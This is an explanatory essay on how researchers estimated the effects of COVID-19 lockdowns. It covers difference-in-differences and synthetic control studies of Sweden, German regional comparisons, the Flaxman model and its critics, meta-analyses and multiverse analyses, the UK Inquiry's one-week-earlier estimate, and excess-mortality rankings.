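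Economists still used the method, since regions that close on different dates seem well suited to it. Goodman-Bacon and Jan Marcus wrote a paper in 2020 on how to apply it to COVID-19 policies. But regions that the virus reached at different times do not follow parallel trends, so in 2021 Brantly Callaway and Tong Li instead proposed comparing only places that were at a similar stage of the epidemic when one of them adopted the policy. Gauthier points out, and Callaway and Li acknowledge, that this still fails if infection rates differ between places and over time for reasons the analyst cannot observe, such as fear.

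American data suggest that these problems occur in practice. On 22 March 2020, the states that locked down first had three times as many confirmed cases per head as the states that never did, and their cases were growing about 50 per cent faster. The first wave also ended by June in the states without lockdowns, so something other than a lockdown must have slowed infections there.

### Sweden as the control group

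Sweden was the obvious comparison country for Europe. Kapoor and Ravi (2020), in *Impact of national lockdown on COVID-19 deaths in select European countries*, compared it with nine countries in turn, using deaths per million people up to 20 May. They concluded that lockdown had saved about 10,500 lives in Germany and 22,500 in the United States. Strangely, lockdown was apparently followed by significantly more deaths in Belgium, France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom than in Sweden.

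The two economists used changes-in-changes, a variant of difference-in-differences that compares whole distributions of outcomes instead of averages and so allows for more kinds of change over time. But their outcome was still the number of deaths per million, not its logarithm, and the countries were at very different stages of their epidemics when they closed.

Difference-in-differences can make an effective lockdown appear to have caused deaths, as an invented example shows. Suppose a country has 8 deaths per million on the day it locks down, and Sweden has 1. Without a lockdown, the number would grow a hundredfold in both by 20 May, to 800 and 100. The lockdown halves the first figure to 400. Difference-in-differences gives (400 − 8) − (100 − 1) = 293, so the lockdown appears to have added 293 deaths per million, although it prevented 400. Comparing the logarithms of deaths would correctly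 show a halving, because deaths grew fiftyfold in the country that locked down and a hundredfold in Sweden.

The same bias favours lockdown in countries with small epidemics. Kapoor and Ravi also report ordinary difference-in-differences estimates for total deaths, in which lockdown looks harmful in the five countries that had more deaths per million than Sweden and helpful in the four that had fewer. The German figure of 10,500 lives saved is therefore no more reliable than the Italian result.

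Kapoor and Ravi suggest that the five countries had locked down too late. That may well be true, but then their estimates mainly measure how large each epidemic already was when the order came. Their lockdown dates are also doubtful. Their charts start the British lockdown on 12 March, eleven days before the stay-at-home order. They also show a national lockdown in the United States from 19 March, but each state decided for itself and several never issued an order.

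The estimated effect of stricter lockdowns in Denmark and Norway depended on the statistical model. *Lockdowns and COVID-19 Deaths in Scandinavia* (Conyon, He and Thomsen, 2020) compared both countries with Sweden using difference-in-differences and found that stricter lockdowns were associated with fewer deaths. Kapoor and Ravi also found this association with difference-in-differences, but they found no significant effect in either country with changes-in-changes.

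### Building a comparison country out of several

Many commentators compared Sweden with Norway and attributed the difference in deaths to policy. Müller (2020) objected in his June 2020 lecture slides, *Die Wirksamkeit von Lockdowns*, that being neighbours does not make two countries comparable. He pointed to the German states, where recorded infections per head varied widely, from lowest in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern to highest in Bavaria, although all were subject to the national restrictions.

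Müller and two colleagues instead used synthetic control, which replaces the single neighbour with a weighted average of several countries. *The lockdown effect* (Born, Dietrich and Müller, 2021), the final version of their paper, estimates what would have happened if Sweden had locked down. This reverses the usual design, because the comparison countries are the ones that had the policy.

They began with a "donor pool" of 13 countries, Norway and the western members of the European Union with more than a million inhabitants. All 13 had locked down. Because the virus arrived at different times, they counted days in each country from the date it passed one recorded infection per million inhabitants, which was 28 February in Sweden and 3 March in Denmark. No country in the pool locked down during its first 13 days, so they used those days as the pre-lockdown period.

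The next step is to choose the weights. If Sweden had 14 infections per million on some day and two donor countries had 10 and 20, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would reproduce the Swedish figure exactly. Born and colleagues had 16 such figures to match: the log of infections on each of the 13 days, population size, the share of people over 65 and the share living in towns. A computer searches for the weights that minimise

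sum over the 16 figures of v × (Sweden's value − weighted average of the donors' values)²

where v is the importance given to each figure. No weight may be negative, and together they must add up to 1. The result was 30 per cent Denmark, 26 per cent the Netherlands, 25 per cent Finland, 15 per cent Norway and 4 per cent Spain.

This synthetic Sweden had almost the same population, age structure and early epidemic as the real one. Its average stringency during lockdown was 68, against 42 for Sweden over the same weeks. The researchers compared the two after the 13 days and treated the difference as the effect of a lockdown from 15 March to 17 May. By 1 September, Sweden had recorded 83,458 new infections. The synthetic Sweden had 21,150, or 75 per cent fewer, and 48 per cent fewer deaths.

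Born and colleagues checked whether such a gap could arise by chance by repeating the procedure with each donor country in Sweden's place. None of them departed from its synthetic version as much as Sweden did, relative to how well the two had matched at first. This makes chance a less likely explanation, but with 14 countries, any given one would come first by luck one time in 14. The test also cannot show why Sweden was different. If more infected travellers had returned to Sweden than to Finland, or if the virus had reached more Swedish care homes, the gap would include those effects too.

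### How the answer for Sweden changed

The same three economists had given a very different answer a year earlier. In the abstract of their first version, which CEPR (2020) published in May, they reported that infections in the synthetic country did "not systematically differ" from those in Sweden. Di Casola, an economist at Sweden's central bank, concluded in the summary *Do lockdowns work?* that a lockdown would not have helped much. By the summer, the team was reporting on VoxEU, an economics website, that a lockdown would have cut infections by almost half.

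| Version | Period covered | Effect on infections | Effect on deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | About the first four weeks | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Summer 2020 | To 17 May | −48% | −34% |
| 2021, matched on infections | To 1 September | −75% | −48% |
| 2021, matched on deaths | To 1 September | −27% | −38% |

The first two versions gave the donor countries the same weights, so the change from no effect to a large one came from the extra weeks of data. Despite using a careful method, the team drew its conclusion too early in May, as did the people who judged reopenings after two weeks.

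Born and colleagues suggest that the effect took three to four weeks to appear because Swedes had voluntarily reduced their contacts. Latour, Peracchi and Spagnolo (2022), in *Assessing alternative indicators for Covid-19 policy evaluation, with a counterfactual for Sweden*, attribute the delay to a change in testing. Until 12 March, Sweden tested people who had returned from high-risk areas. Then it ran short of equipment and limited tests to medical staff and severely ill patients. In the 2021 version, the 13 days used for matching end on 11 March. The weights therefore come from a period of relatively wide testing, and Sweden's recorded infections were artificially low from the next day.

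Later, testing probably distorted the comparison in the opposite direction. Sweden offered free tests to everyone from 4 June. Between 19 May and 1 September, its recorded infections rose by about 170 per cent but its deaths by only 55 per cent. Born and colleagues compared how often Sweden and the synthetic country tested and found no systematic change that could explain their results. Even so, the 75 per cent reduction in infections is less reliable than the estimates for deaths.

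Latour and colleagues repeated the analysis with eight indicators, including the share of tests that were positive and deaths adjusted for excess mortality. They found larger effects than Born and colleagues had, beginning within a week of the lockdown. Agreement among several imperfect indicators is reassuring. But infections usually take more than a week to appear in the case count, and even longer to appear in the death count, so some of this early gap may come from differences that existed before the lockdown.

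#### Which countries go into the average

The estimates for deaths also depend heavily on the choice of donor countries. Born and colleagues removed each of the four main donors in turn and recalculated the weights. Without Finland, the synthetic Sweden had 1,065 deaths by September, 82 per cent fewer than the real Sweden. Without the Netherlands, it had 4,302, or 26 per cent fewer. The estimated reduction in infections stayed between 71 and 77 per cent.

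Removing a country changes the result so much because others take its place. In the earlier version that Müller presented, leaving out the Netherlands gave Belgium a weight of 19 per cent, and leaving out Finland gave Austria 43 per cent. Belgium had far more deaths per head than Austria, so a synthetic Sweden with about a fifth of its weight on Belgium also has many more deaths. The early infection counts give little information about which mixture better represents Sweden.

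When Born and colleagues matched on deaths instead of infections, the synthetic country became 57.5 per cent Belgium, 25 per cent Portugal and 17 per cent Finland. It is hard to see how Sweden could be mostly Nordic by one measure and mostly Belgian by the other. Matching on deaths also creates a timing problem, because it counts each country's days from when it reached one death per 100,000 inhabitants. Finland reached that mark around 12 April, 27 days after its lockdown. With a delay of about 21 days from infection to reported death, the lockdown was already lowering Finnish deaths by then. Matching Sweden to those lowered deaths would make the estimated effect of a lockdown too small. Born and colleagues considered this unlikely to matter because they assumed a delay of four to six weeks between cases and deaths.

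Every version that includes data beyond the first weeks shows an effect in the same direction, and a separate study described in UNSW's *What a doppelganger Sweden teaches us about their COVID-19 strategy* (2020) also concluded that stricter measures would have reduced infections. These results are reasonable evidence that Sweden would have had fewer deaths in the first wave under its neighbours' rules. But a range of 26 to 82 per cent is too wide to be much help to a government judging the size of the benefit. Born and colleagues add that Swedes may have been more careful because they saw other countries close. If so, Sweden does not show what would have happened if no European country had locked down.

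### Comparing regions within one country

Regions of the same country usually share a health system, a language and national news, and often the same rules for counting deaths. Comparing them therefore avoids many of the differences that complicate comparisons between Sweden and Belgium, but it is difficult to find regions that had different policies.

Huber and Langen (2020), in *The Impact of Response Measures on COVID-19-Related Hospitalization and Death Rates*, got round this problem by comparing regions at different stages of the epidemic. Germany and Switzerland closed shops and schools nationwide in mid-March, when some regions had many infections and others hardly any. They counted each region's epidemic from the day it reached one confirmed infection per 10,000 inhabitants. The German district of Heinsberg reached that level 19 days before the lockdown, while several other districts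 reached it only afterwards. In Switzerland, when the lockdown began, Basel-Stadt was 12 days into its epidemic and St. Gallen was on its first day.

They then compared regions on the same day of each region's epidemic, allowing for population density, age, income and the early growth of cases. After 28 days, German districts that had locked down late in their epidemics had 0.7 more deaths per 10,000 inhabitants than those that had locked down early. The published version, *Timing matters*, gives 0.6. This difference is large, since Germany as a whole had only about 0.55 deaths per 10,000 on 21 April. In Switzerland, a late lockdown was associated with one to two more deaths per 10,000 after six weeks, though with a wide margin of error.

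The German death rates began to diverge only about two and a half weeks into the epidemic, which fits the delay between infection and death. But the lockdown came on almost the same date everywhere, so a district that locked down "early" was one the virus had reached later. As in countries reached late, people there had also become careful at an earlier stage of their local epidemic. The comparison therefore measures the combined benefit of everything that changed in mid-March, including the lockdown.

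The same approach can give odd results when regions differ in timing by months. *Lockdown effects in US states* (Carneiro, Ferreira and colleagues, 2020) estimated that American states would have had about twice as many cases within roughly three weeks if they had not locked down. The study aligned states by the day of their first case and used a method related to synthetic control, with only six states as controls. One of the six was California, the first state to order people to stay at home. It qualified because its first case was in January and its order came more than 50 days later. The estimate of what would have happened without a lockdown in Georgia or New York in late March and April therefore relies partly on data from California in February, when few Americans were worried about the virus.

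#### Curfews, fines and an election in Bavaria

Because German states could add to the national rules, researchers could also study individual measures. Huber and Langen found no evidence that the curfews in some states reduced deaths beyond the effect of the national two-person limit. Nuffield College's *Effective penalties for violating lockdown* (2020) describes a study by Seung Hoon Chae and Hyung Jun Park on whether fines for breaking the rules slowed the spread in Germany. These questions are narrower than whether a national model worked, and regional data are better suited to them.

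A region can differ from its neighbours in more than the measure under study. Bavaria, whose fines and curfew made it a natural test case, held municipal elections on 15 March 2020. In *The Toll of Voting in a Pandemic?*, Wuppermann, Güntner and colleagues built a synthetic control for each of Bavaria's 96 districts from districts elsewhere in Germany. Over a third of Bavaria's increase in positive tests up to 4 April, about 86 per 100,000 inhabitants, remained unexplained by differences in age, economy, health or distance from Ischgl. The elections are one possible cause. Infections from that single day would raise Bavaria's count in late March, and the effect would then fade. An analyst comparing Bavaria with other states after that would see its infections slow more sharply, and could credit the fines even if the fines had no effect.

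Governments also tend to introduce several measures together. In the following winter, 15 of the 26 counties in the state of Hesse imposed night curfews, for 28 days on average. *Measuring the effect of COVID-19-related night curfews in a bundled intervention* uses this difference between counties, but the curfews were part of a package, so comparing counties cannot easily separate their effect from that of the other measures.

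Researchers can study reopenings in the same way. In a trial in spring 2021, the city of Tübingen relaxed its restrictions and relied on rapid tests instead. Weekly cases in the county rose from below 50 per 100,000 inhabitants to almost 150 by Easter, and many people declared that "Tübingen failed". *Is large-scale rapid CoV-2 testing a substitute for lockdowns?* notes that cases might have risen without the trial, and compares the county with others that had similar epidemics, populations and commuting patterns beforehand. Even well-matched counties would differ in testing, and a city that tests its shoppers will find infections that other places miss.

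#### From regions to national models

Huber and Langen estimated that each extra day before the lockdown added 0.04 to 0.05 deaths per 10,000 inhabitants after a month. Across Germany, that is roughly 330 to 415 deaths for a one-day delay. This calculation works only for short delays. It can't be multiplied by 60 to estimate the deaths from a two-month delay, because unchecked infections grow exponentially, while frightened people reduce their contacts.

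Every German district was under the national rules, so the data contain no example of Germany under the Swedish approach. National testing capacity, wage support and the chancellor's television addresses also reached every district. A comparison between districts can't show the effect of anything they all shared, which includes much of what people meant when they praised the German model.

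## Why estimates of lockdown effects range from near zero to very large

*Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (Flaxman, Mishra et al., 2020) estimated that government measures had prevented about 3.1 million deaths in eleven European countries by 4 May 2020. *Were COVID-19 lockdowns worth it?* (Herby, Jonung and Hanke, 2024) reviewed other studies and concluded that lockdowns had prevented 6,000 to 23,000 deaths in all of Europe that spring.

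Most of this gap comes from what each team compared lockdowns with, and little of it comes from errors in the death counts. Flaxman and colleagues compared lockdowns with an epidemic in which nobody changed their behaviour, while Herby and colleagues compared them with governments only making recommendations. The statistician Andrew Gelman wrote in *What about that new paper estimating the effects of lockdowns etc?* (2021) that lockdowns have an effect only "compared to the alternative".

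### Working backwards from deaths

Flaxman and colleagues built a model of infection and death and searched for the values of R that would reproduce the daily deaths in Austria, Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Norway, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. They used deaths rather than case counts because countries tested so differently. They did not use one country as a control for another.

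In the model, each day's new infections equal R multiplied by the number of recent infections, weighted by how likely people are to pass on the virus at each stage. A fixed share of those infections, the IFR, ends in death some weeks later. R can change only on the day a government starts a measure:

R = starting R × exp(−sum of the effects of measures in force − extra effect of the country's last measure)

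An effect of 0.7, for example, halves R. The model includes five measures: school closures, isolation of people with symptoms, bans on public events, advice on social distancing, and lockdown. Each measure has the same effect in every country, except that the last one a country introduced has an additional effect specific to that country.

Average R fell by 82 per cent, from 3.8 to 0.66. Flaxman and colleagues attributed an 81 per cent reduction to lockdown (uncertainty range 75 to 87 per cent). Governments introduced the other measures too close together for the model to separate their effects.

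The overall fall in R is well supported. For Germany, the model gave 0.71 in early May, and the RKI estimated 0.76 from reported cases. For France, the model gave 0.68, compared with 0.67 from hospital records. Researchers disagree about how much of the fall lockdowns caused.

The estimate of 3.1 million prevented deaths comes from rerunning the model with R fixed at its starting value. Adding the 129,000 people who did die gives about 3.2 million deaths in that scenario. At an IFR of about 1 per cent, more than 300 million of the eleven countries' 375 million inhabitants would have had to catch the virus by early spring. Flaxman and colleagues called the scenario "illustrative only", since people would have become more careful even without orders. They added that overwhelmed hospitals would have increased deaths. According to *The coronavirus response*, the Belgian state nevertheless cited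 the study in court as evidence that its policy had saved 120,000 lives.

Immunity appears to have lowered R only slightly by early May 2020. Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020) pointed out, in a commentary on Flaxman and colleagues' paper, that R falls by itself as people become immune. But Flaxman and colleagues estimated that only about 4 per cent of people had been infected by 4 May, and a large antibody survey in Spain closely matched their figure for that country. Immunity on that scale lowers an R of 3.8 to about 3.65.

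A more serious problem is that people become cautious gradually. In a hypothetical country, R falls from 3 to 2, then to 1.2, then to 0.7 over successive generations of infection, purely because people are frightened. The government bans events when R reaches 2 and orders a lockdown when it reaches 0.7, and neither measure has any effect. A model in which R can change only on those two dates can reproduce the same number of infections with an R of 3, then 1.55, then 0.7. The estimated effects would then be a 48 per cent cut in R from the ban and a further 55 per cent cut from the lockdown.

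### Sweden and the last measure

Sweden was the only one of the eleven countries without a lockdown, yet its R also fell below 1. Soltesz and colleagues re-ran the published code to see how the model accounted for this. In a critique in *Nature*, they reported that banning public events had apparently lowered R by 71 per cent in Sweden but by less than 2 per cent in the other ten countries.

The model could produce such different results because the events ban was Sweden's last measure, so the model included an extra effect for it. When Soltesz and colleagues removed that effect, the model no longer fitted Swedish deaths.

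They then changed which Swedish measure came last, and each time the model attributed most of the fall in R to that measure. The test was reasonable because the dates were partly a matter of judgement. Early versions of the model dated Sweden's events ban to mid-March, when gatherings were limited to 500 people, while the published version used the stricter limit of 29 March. It was also debatable whether distance teaching for older pupils counted as closing schools.

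Banning events is unlikely to have worked extremely well in the one country that did not lock down and hardly at all in the ten that did. More probably, R fell in all eleven countries during the second half of March for several reasons, and the model attributed the fall to whatever each government did last. Soltesz and colleagues wrote that the measures had "indisputably contributed" to slowing the virus, but that these data could not show how much each had done. Although R fell in Sweden without a lockdown, Born and colleagues' comparison suggests that a lockdown would have reduced deaths there.

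Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020) replied in *Nature*. Their original paper had already stated the assumption that R responds immediately to measures and not to gradual changes in behaviour. In January 2021 Samir Bhatt, a co-author, told Gelman that the difference between mandatory and voluntary measures was very important but still very hard to estimate, and that researchers needed surveys of how people had behaved.

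### Testing models on countries they have not seen

In *How Robust are the Estimated Effects of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions against COVID-19?*, Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues (2020) tested which results hold when a model's assumptions change. They ran eight models on the same data, which covered nine measures in 41 countries from January to the end of May 2020. The models included one by Flaxman and colleagues and one that Sharma and Mindermann's group had published earlier with Jan Brauner as lead author.

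They used two main tests. In the first, they estimated the effects of measures without data from six of the countries, then predicted cases and deaths there. In the second, they removed one measure at a time from the model, or added measures it had not included before. If removing school closures makes business closures look much more effective, the estimate for business closures probably also includes the effects of other things missing from the model, such as fear.

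The models did better on both tests when they included "transmission noise", a term that lets transmission drift from day to day for reasons unrelated to the listed measures. If people become more careful on a day when no measure begins, this term can account for the change. Without it, the model tends to attribute the change to a measure that started at about the same time. Sharma and colleagues therefore dropped the two models that lacked the term, including the one by Flaxman and colleagues.

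They tested the remaining six with different countries, reporting delays and generation times. In total the study covered more than 600 combinations of model, data and assumptions, and the broad pattern held:

- Closing schools and universities together was among the most effective measures.
- Bans on gatherings worked better the lower the limit was.
- Closing most non-essential businesses added only a little to closing the riskiest ones.
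- Stay-at-home orders were consistently among the least effective measures.

The last result need not contradict the 81 per cent that Flaxman and colleagues found for lockdown, because the two studies measured different things. Flaxman and colleagues had no separate category for business closures, so their lockdown effect includes them. Sharma and colleagues estimated what a stay-at-home order added when schools and businesses were usually already closed and events cancelled. They proved mathematically that their models estimate this additional effect on average, and that it depends on the other measures in force at the time.

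Estimates of a lockdown's effect depend on which measures the word covers. In a hypothetical epidemic, R starts at 3.6. Closing schools cuts it by 40 per cent, then closing businesses and banning gatherings each cut it by a further 30 per cent, to 1.06. A stay-at-home order then cuts it by 15 per cent, to 0.90. Researchers who call the whole package a lockdown will report a 75 per cent reduction, while those who mean only the order will report 15 per cent. Even the smaller effect matters here, because it brings R below 1 and the epidemic starts to shrink.

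If people become more careful in the same week that schools close, all eight models would attribute the effect of that caution to the closure, and transmission noise does not correct this. For this reason, Sharma and colleagues warned against treating their estimates as causal. A result that holds across 600 variations can still be wrong if every variation shares the same flaw.

### A meta-analysis with a small average effect

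Herby and colleagues tried to separate the effect of orders from that of voluntary caution by searching for studies that measured the difference in deaths between places with stricter and milder rules. From 19,646 search results they kept 32 studies, and 22 of those reported enough detail to be combined in a meta-analysis, a weighted average of the studies' results.

Eight of the 22 studies used the Oxford stringency index. Europe's average score between mid-March and mid-April 2020 was 76, and Herby and colleagues calculated that a policy of recommendations alone would have scored 44. They used each study's result to estimate the effect of that 32-point difference. Ashraf, for example, estimated that each point was associated with 0.2 fewer deaths per million people. Over 32 points and 748 million Europeans, that comes to about 4,800 deaths prevented, or 2.8 per cent of the deaths Europe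 had recorded by 20 May.

The eight stringency studies gave a weighted average of 3.2 per cent fewer deaths. Herby and colleagues combined the results of the other 14 studies, which examined individual measures, and got 10.7 per cent. The first version of their work, *A Literature Review and Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Lockdowns* (2022), had given 0.2 per cent for the stringency studies.

#### How the weights affect the result

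Herby and colleagues gave more weight to studies with smaller standard errors, a measure of how much an estimate could vary by chance. These are the eight stringency estimates, with each one's share of the total weight calculated from their figures:

| Change in deaths | Standard error (percentage points) | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|
| +11.7% | 1.4 | 9% |
| −0.3% | 0.8 | 16% |
| −2.4% | 0.6 | 24% |
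| −4.0% | 0.4 | 34% |
| −7.5% | 2.0 | 7% |
| −16.3% | 4.5 | 3% |
| −16.9% | 2.8 | 5% |
| −35.3% | 9.1 | 1% |

Three studies that found small effects have three quarters of the weight. Estimates of −2.4, −16.3 and −35.3 per cent are all about four standard errors from zero, so the statistical evidence for an effect is about equally strong in each. But the first has eight times the weight of the second and sixteen times that of the third, because a larger estimate with the same statistical significance has a larger standard error and therefore gets less weight.

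Weighting studies by their precision would be reasonable if they differed only by chance, but the estimates of −4.0 and +11.7 per cent are about ten standard errors apart. Differences in countries, periods and methods must matter more than random error, and the standard errors do not measure those differences. A more equal weighting is therefore easier to defend. Herby and colleagues report a plain average of 8.9 per cent fewer deaths, a median of 5.8, and 2.8 from a more conventional weighting. The choice of weights could nearly triple the estimate, but could not bring it close to that of Flaxman and colleagues.

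The figure of 10.7 per cent is also fragile. It includes an apparent 5.9 per cent increase in deaths from limiting gatherings, and small increases from cancelling public events and restricting internal movement. Each of these three estimates comes from a single study. Setting them to zero would raise the total to about 18 per cent. Herby and colleagues' sensitivity analysis gives a range of 0.5 to 15.8 per cent.

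#### Which studies the average leaves out

Nicolas Banholzer and other researchers criticised the first version, and Herby and colleagues answered them in *A Reply to “Comment on ‘A Literature Review and Meta-Analysis’”* (2023). According to the reply, the critics objected that "lockdown" was too vague a term, that the combined effect of measures mattered more than the effect of each one, that deaths were not the only relevant outcome, and that strict rules for including studies could not replace an assessment of their quality.

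The first objection has some force, because Herby and colleagues count any policy with at least one compulsory measure as a lockdown, and by that definition Sweden had one. The IEA, the London think tank that published a book version of the study, described the 3.2 per cent as the benefit over less strict lockdowns such as Sweden's. The number therefore cannot show what would have happened with no compulsory measures. Herby and colleagues acknowledge that a few rules may have been necessary to change people's behaviour, and that their result may mean only that mild lockdowns worked almost as well as strict ones.

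They replied to the second and third objections that the combined effect was also small, and that overcrowded hospitals would have shown up in the death figures.

The choice of studies matters more. Herby and colleagues excluded the Flaxman and Brauner studies because neither could separate the effects of orders from those of voluntary caution. That reason is fair, since Brauner's team also wrote that closing schools might have worked partly by signalling that the situation was serious. But Herby and colleagues accepted only studies with a difference-in-differences design, which has problems when epidemics grow exponentially. For example, Ashraf's estimate is a fixed number of deaths per million for each stringency point. Comparing death totals in this way led Kapoor and Ravi to the odd result that lockdown had increased deaths in Italy.

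They also excluded synthetic control studies, such as Born and colleagues' work on Sweden, because each examined only one place and the period before lockdown was too short for matching. They say including one or two of these studies would not have changed the result much.

Finally, they excluded studies that looked only at when governments locked down. They had decided on this rule in September 2021 but mistakenly left it out of their published protocol. They argue that a study of well-timed lockdowns exaggerates the effect of an average one. The exclusion makes sense for their question, but it also means we can learn little from their average about what an earlier lockdown would have done.

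### From one null result to 100,000 models

In a paper discussed in Gelman's post, Eran Bendavid of Stanford University and others compared the growth of cases in eight countries with that in Sweden and South Korea, which had not ordered people to stay at home or closed businesses. None of the 16 comparisons showed a clear benefit from the eight countries' stricter measures.

Seth Flaxman objected that the media often report "lack of evidence for an effect" as if it meant "no effect". Bhatt pointed out that South Korea had tested widely from the start, whereas Britain was testing mainly hospital patients by March, so Britain's case count followed infections with a longer delay. Comparing growth in the two countries over the same weeks could easily hide the effect of a lockdown.

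In *Epidemic outcomes following government responses to COVID-19*, Bendavid and Patel (2024) ran 99,736 models. They used daily data on 16 types of government response in 181 countries during 2020 and 2021, and looked at four outcomes: cases, infections, COVID-19 deaths and excess deaths from all causes. Researchers call this a multiverse analysis because it covers many of the choices that different analysts might have made. In 42 per cent of the models, outcomes improved after stricter responses. In an article for the health news site STAT, they took this to mean that the world had learned little about how to stop the pandemic.

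The models share data and many assumptions, so thousands of them can be wrong for the same reason, and the 42 per cent should not be read as a vote or a probability. For example, closing schools might reduce the weekly growth of infections from 40 to 20 per cent, but governments might close schools only where infections are growing quickly. A country with a small outbreak keeps its schools open and has growth of 10 per cent. A simple comparison of the two countries would make the closure look harmful, even if the analyst switched from cases to deaths or lengthened the delay by a week. If this bias is common, even a useful measure could appear helpful in fewer than half of the models.

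If the measures had done nothing and there were no bias, about half of the models would have shown an improvement by chance. The observed 42 per cent is compatible with no effect, but also with a real benefit that bias has hidden. The analysis does show that someone who wants evidence for or against strict measures can find tens of thousands of models that provide it. A single published estimate from this kind of data therefore deserves little confidence unless its design accounts for why governments acted.

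Sharma and colleagues got much more stable results from their 600 tests because they discarded models that had performed badly and varied only a small family of similar ones. Bendavid and Patel kept a far wider range of models. How robust a finding looks therefore depends on which alternatives the researchers consider reasonable.

### One week earlier in England

In November 2025, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the lockdown of 23 March 2020 should have begun a week earlier. According to its *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July.

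The report's executive summary made the stronger claim that modelling "has established" a reduction of 48 per cent. That percentage came from evidence by Neil Ferguson of Imperial College and a paper by Knock and others. The Inquiry calculated the 23,000 itself by subtracting the modelled number of deaths from the actual number.

Ed Humpherson, the head of Britain's statistics regulator, wrote in a letter of 19 February 2026, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, that "established" overstated how certain the figure was. More basically, he corrected the executive summary, which had described the 23,000 as the effect of moving only the mandatory lockdown a week earlier. On 16 March, a week before the lockdown, the government had advised people to keep their distance and households with symptoms to isolate. Ferguson had confirmed to the regulator that the model moved this advice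 to 9 March as well.

The distinction can matter a great deal. In an invented example, infections double every four days until the government issues advice, grow by 40 per cent during the week of advice, and fall once the lockdown begins. If the government skips the week of advice and locks down on 16 March, infections peak 29 per cent lower than under the actual timing. If it gives the advice on 9 March and locks down on 16 March, they peak 70 per cent lower. Most of the additional benefit comes from slowing growth during a week when infections would otherwise have more than tripled.

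In his reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definitive. He noted that the main report used more cautious wording, and that the paper by Knock and others had not made clear that its scenario included the voluntary measures. But he kept the finding that an earlier lockdown would have saved many thousands of lives, because Hallett had based it on all the evidence rather than on one model. Humpherson had not questioned that finding.

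The finding may well be right, but the 23,000 figure doesn't show how much the legal order alone would have added. The Inquiry's summary says that if the advice had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary, which implies that the advice could have produced much of the effect.

#### A similar figure for Italy

*Excess Deaths and Hospital Admissions for COVID-19 Due to a Late Implementation* (Palladino, Bollon and colleagues, 2020) reached a similar figure for Italy with a much simpler method. It estimated that if Italy had locked down on 2 March instead of 9 March, 12,800 fewer people would have died by 3 May, a reduction of 44 per cent.

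They fitted one growth rate to daily cases before the lockdown took effect and another to cases afterwards, a method called interrupted time series analysis. Allowing two weeks for infections to appear in the count, they placed the break at 23 March. Before it, cases grew by about 15 per cent a day. After it, they fell by about 2 per cent a day. The researchers then moved the break forward by a week:

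change in later daily cases = exp(−0.16 × 7) − 1 ≈ −67 per cent

Here 0.16 is the difference between the two daily growth rates on a logarithmic scale. Total cases fell slightly less, by 60 per cent, because moving the break could not prevent infections that had already happened. A model of hospital care then converted cases into deaths.

The method attributes the whole change in growth to the lockdown, including the effects of people's fear after seeing pictures of hospitals in Lombardy and of later measures such as the halt to non-essential industry. It also assumes that all of these would have come a week earlier if the lockdown had. The Italian estimate is weak support for the English one, because both calculations move all or most of what slowed the epidemic a week earlier, during rapid growth, and any calculation that does this will show a large fall in deaths.

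#### Can 3 per cent and 48 per cent both be right?

Writing in UnHerd (2025), the economist David Paton compared the Inquiry's 48 per cent with the meta-analysis's 3 per cent and called the higher figure "simply not credible". The IEA expresses the lower figure as 1,700 deaths prevented in England and Wales by the whole spring lockdown, and Herby and Jonung gave a range of 1,700 to 6,000 in *Painful lockdowns a global policy failure that must never be repeated* (2023). The Inquiry estimated that starting the lockdown one week earlier would have prevented 23,000 deaths in England alone.

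Paton also cited the statistician Simon Wood, who inferred infections from deaths with fewer assumptions than Flaxman and colleagues and found that infections in England were already falling before the lockdown. Knock and others, by contrast, estimated that R was at or above 1 in every English region just before the lockdown. If Wood is right, the lockdown order did not start the decline, and issuing it earlier, with nothing else changed, would have saved fewer lives than the model by Knock and others implies. But whatever had already slowed the epidemic would have prevented many of the mid-March infections if it had happened a week earlier.

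The 3 per cent and the 48 per cent are therefore less contradictory than Paton suggests. The first is an estimate of what strict rules added to recommendations, and the second is an estimate of the effect of introducing both a week sooner. Herby (2026) makes the same distinction when he criticises the Royal Society for measuring society's whole response to the pandemic instead of the effect of compulsory rules. Even if the rules added very little, issuing the recommendations a week earlier could have prevented a large share of the deaths.

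## What later death totals did to the 2020 rankings

In 2020, commentators ranked countries by the deaths each government attributed to COVID-19. Most researchers now prefer excess mortality, which is based on deaths from all causes. Some countries moved in the rankings because of this change, and others because of what happened in the years after the first reopenings.

### What counted as a COVID-19 death

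Countries defined a COVID-19 death differently. Belgium included care home residents whom doctors suspected of having had the disease, even without a test. Denmark counted anyone who died within 30 days of a positive test, whatever the cause. Until August 2020, England counted the death of anyone who had ever tested positive, so a person who recovered in April and died of a heart attack in July was counted as a COVID-19 death. When the government introduced a 28-day limit, the British total fell by more than 5,000.

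In May 2020, Belgium had the highest reported COVID-19 death rate of any sizeable country. It ranked fourth when Britain's statistics office, the ONS, compared deaths from all causes. England ranked first, followed by Spain and Scotland. By 29 May, England's age-adjusted death rate for the year was 7.55 per cent above its average for 2015 to 2019, and Belgium's was 3.89 per cent above, as Crew and Jones reported for the news agency PA. Belgium's broad definition of a COVID-19 death probably explains much of the change in its rank.

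The ONS preferred deaths from all causes because they don't depend on how a country certifies COVID-19 deaths, and because they include indirect deaths, such as those from delayed treatment. But excess mortality can differ from the number of COVID-19 deaths, because it falls when restrictions prevent deaths from flu or traffic accidents and rises during a heatwave.

Some governments also appear to have hidden deaths. The economists Karlinsky and Shayo (2026), in *Manipulation of information in times of crisis*, collected mortality data from 134 countries for 2020 and 2021. They estimated that COVID-19 had killed 12.47 million people in these countries, which had reported 5.08 million deaths. They concluded that between 45 and 55 per cent of governments had misreported their deaths, and that a limited ability to diagnose and record the disease could not explain most of the gap. Misreporting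 was worse in countries that had few checks on the government, held elections in these years, or had a communist past.

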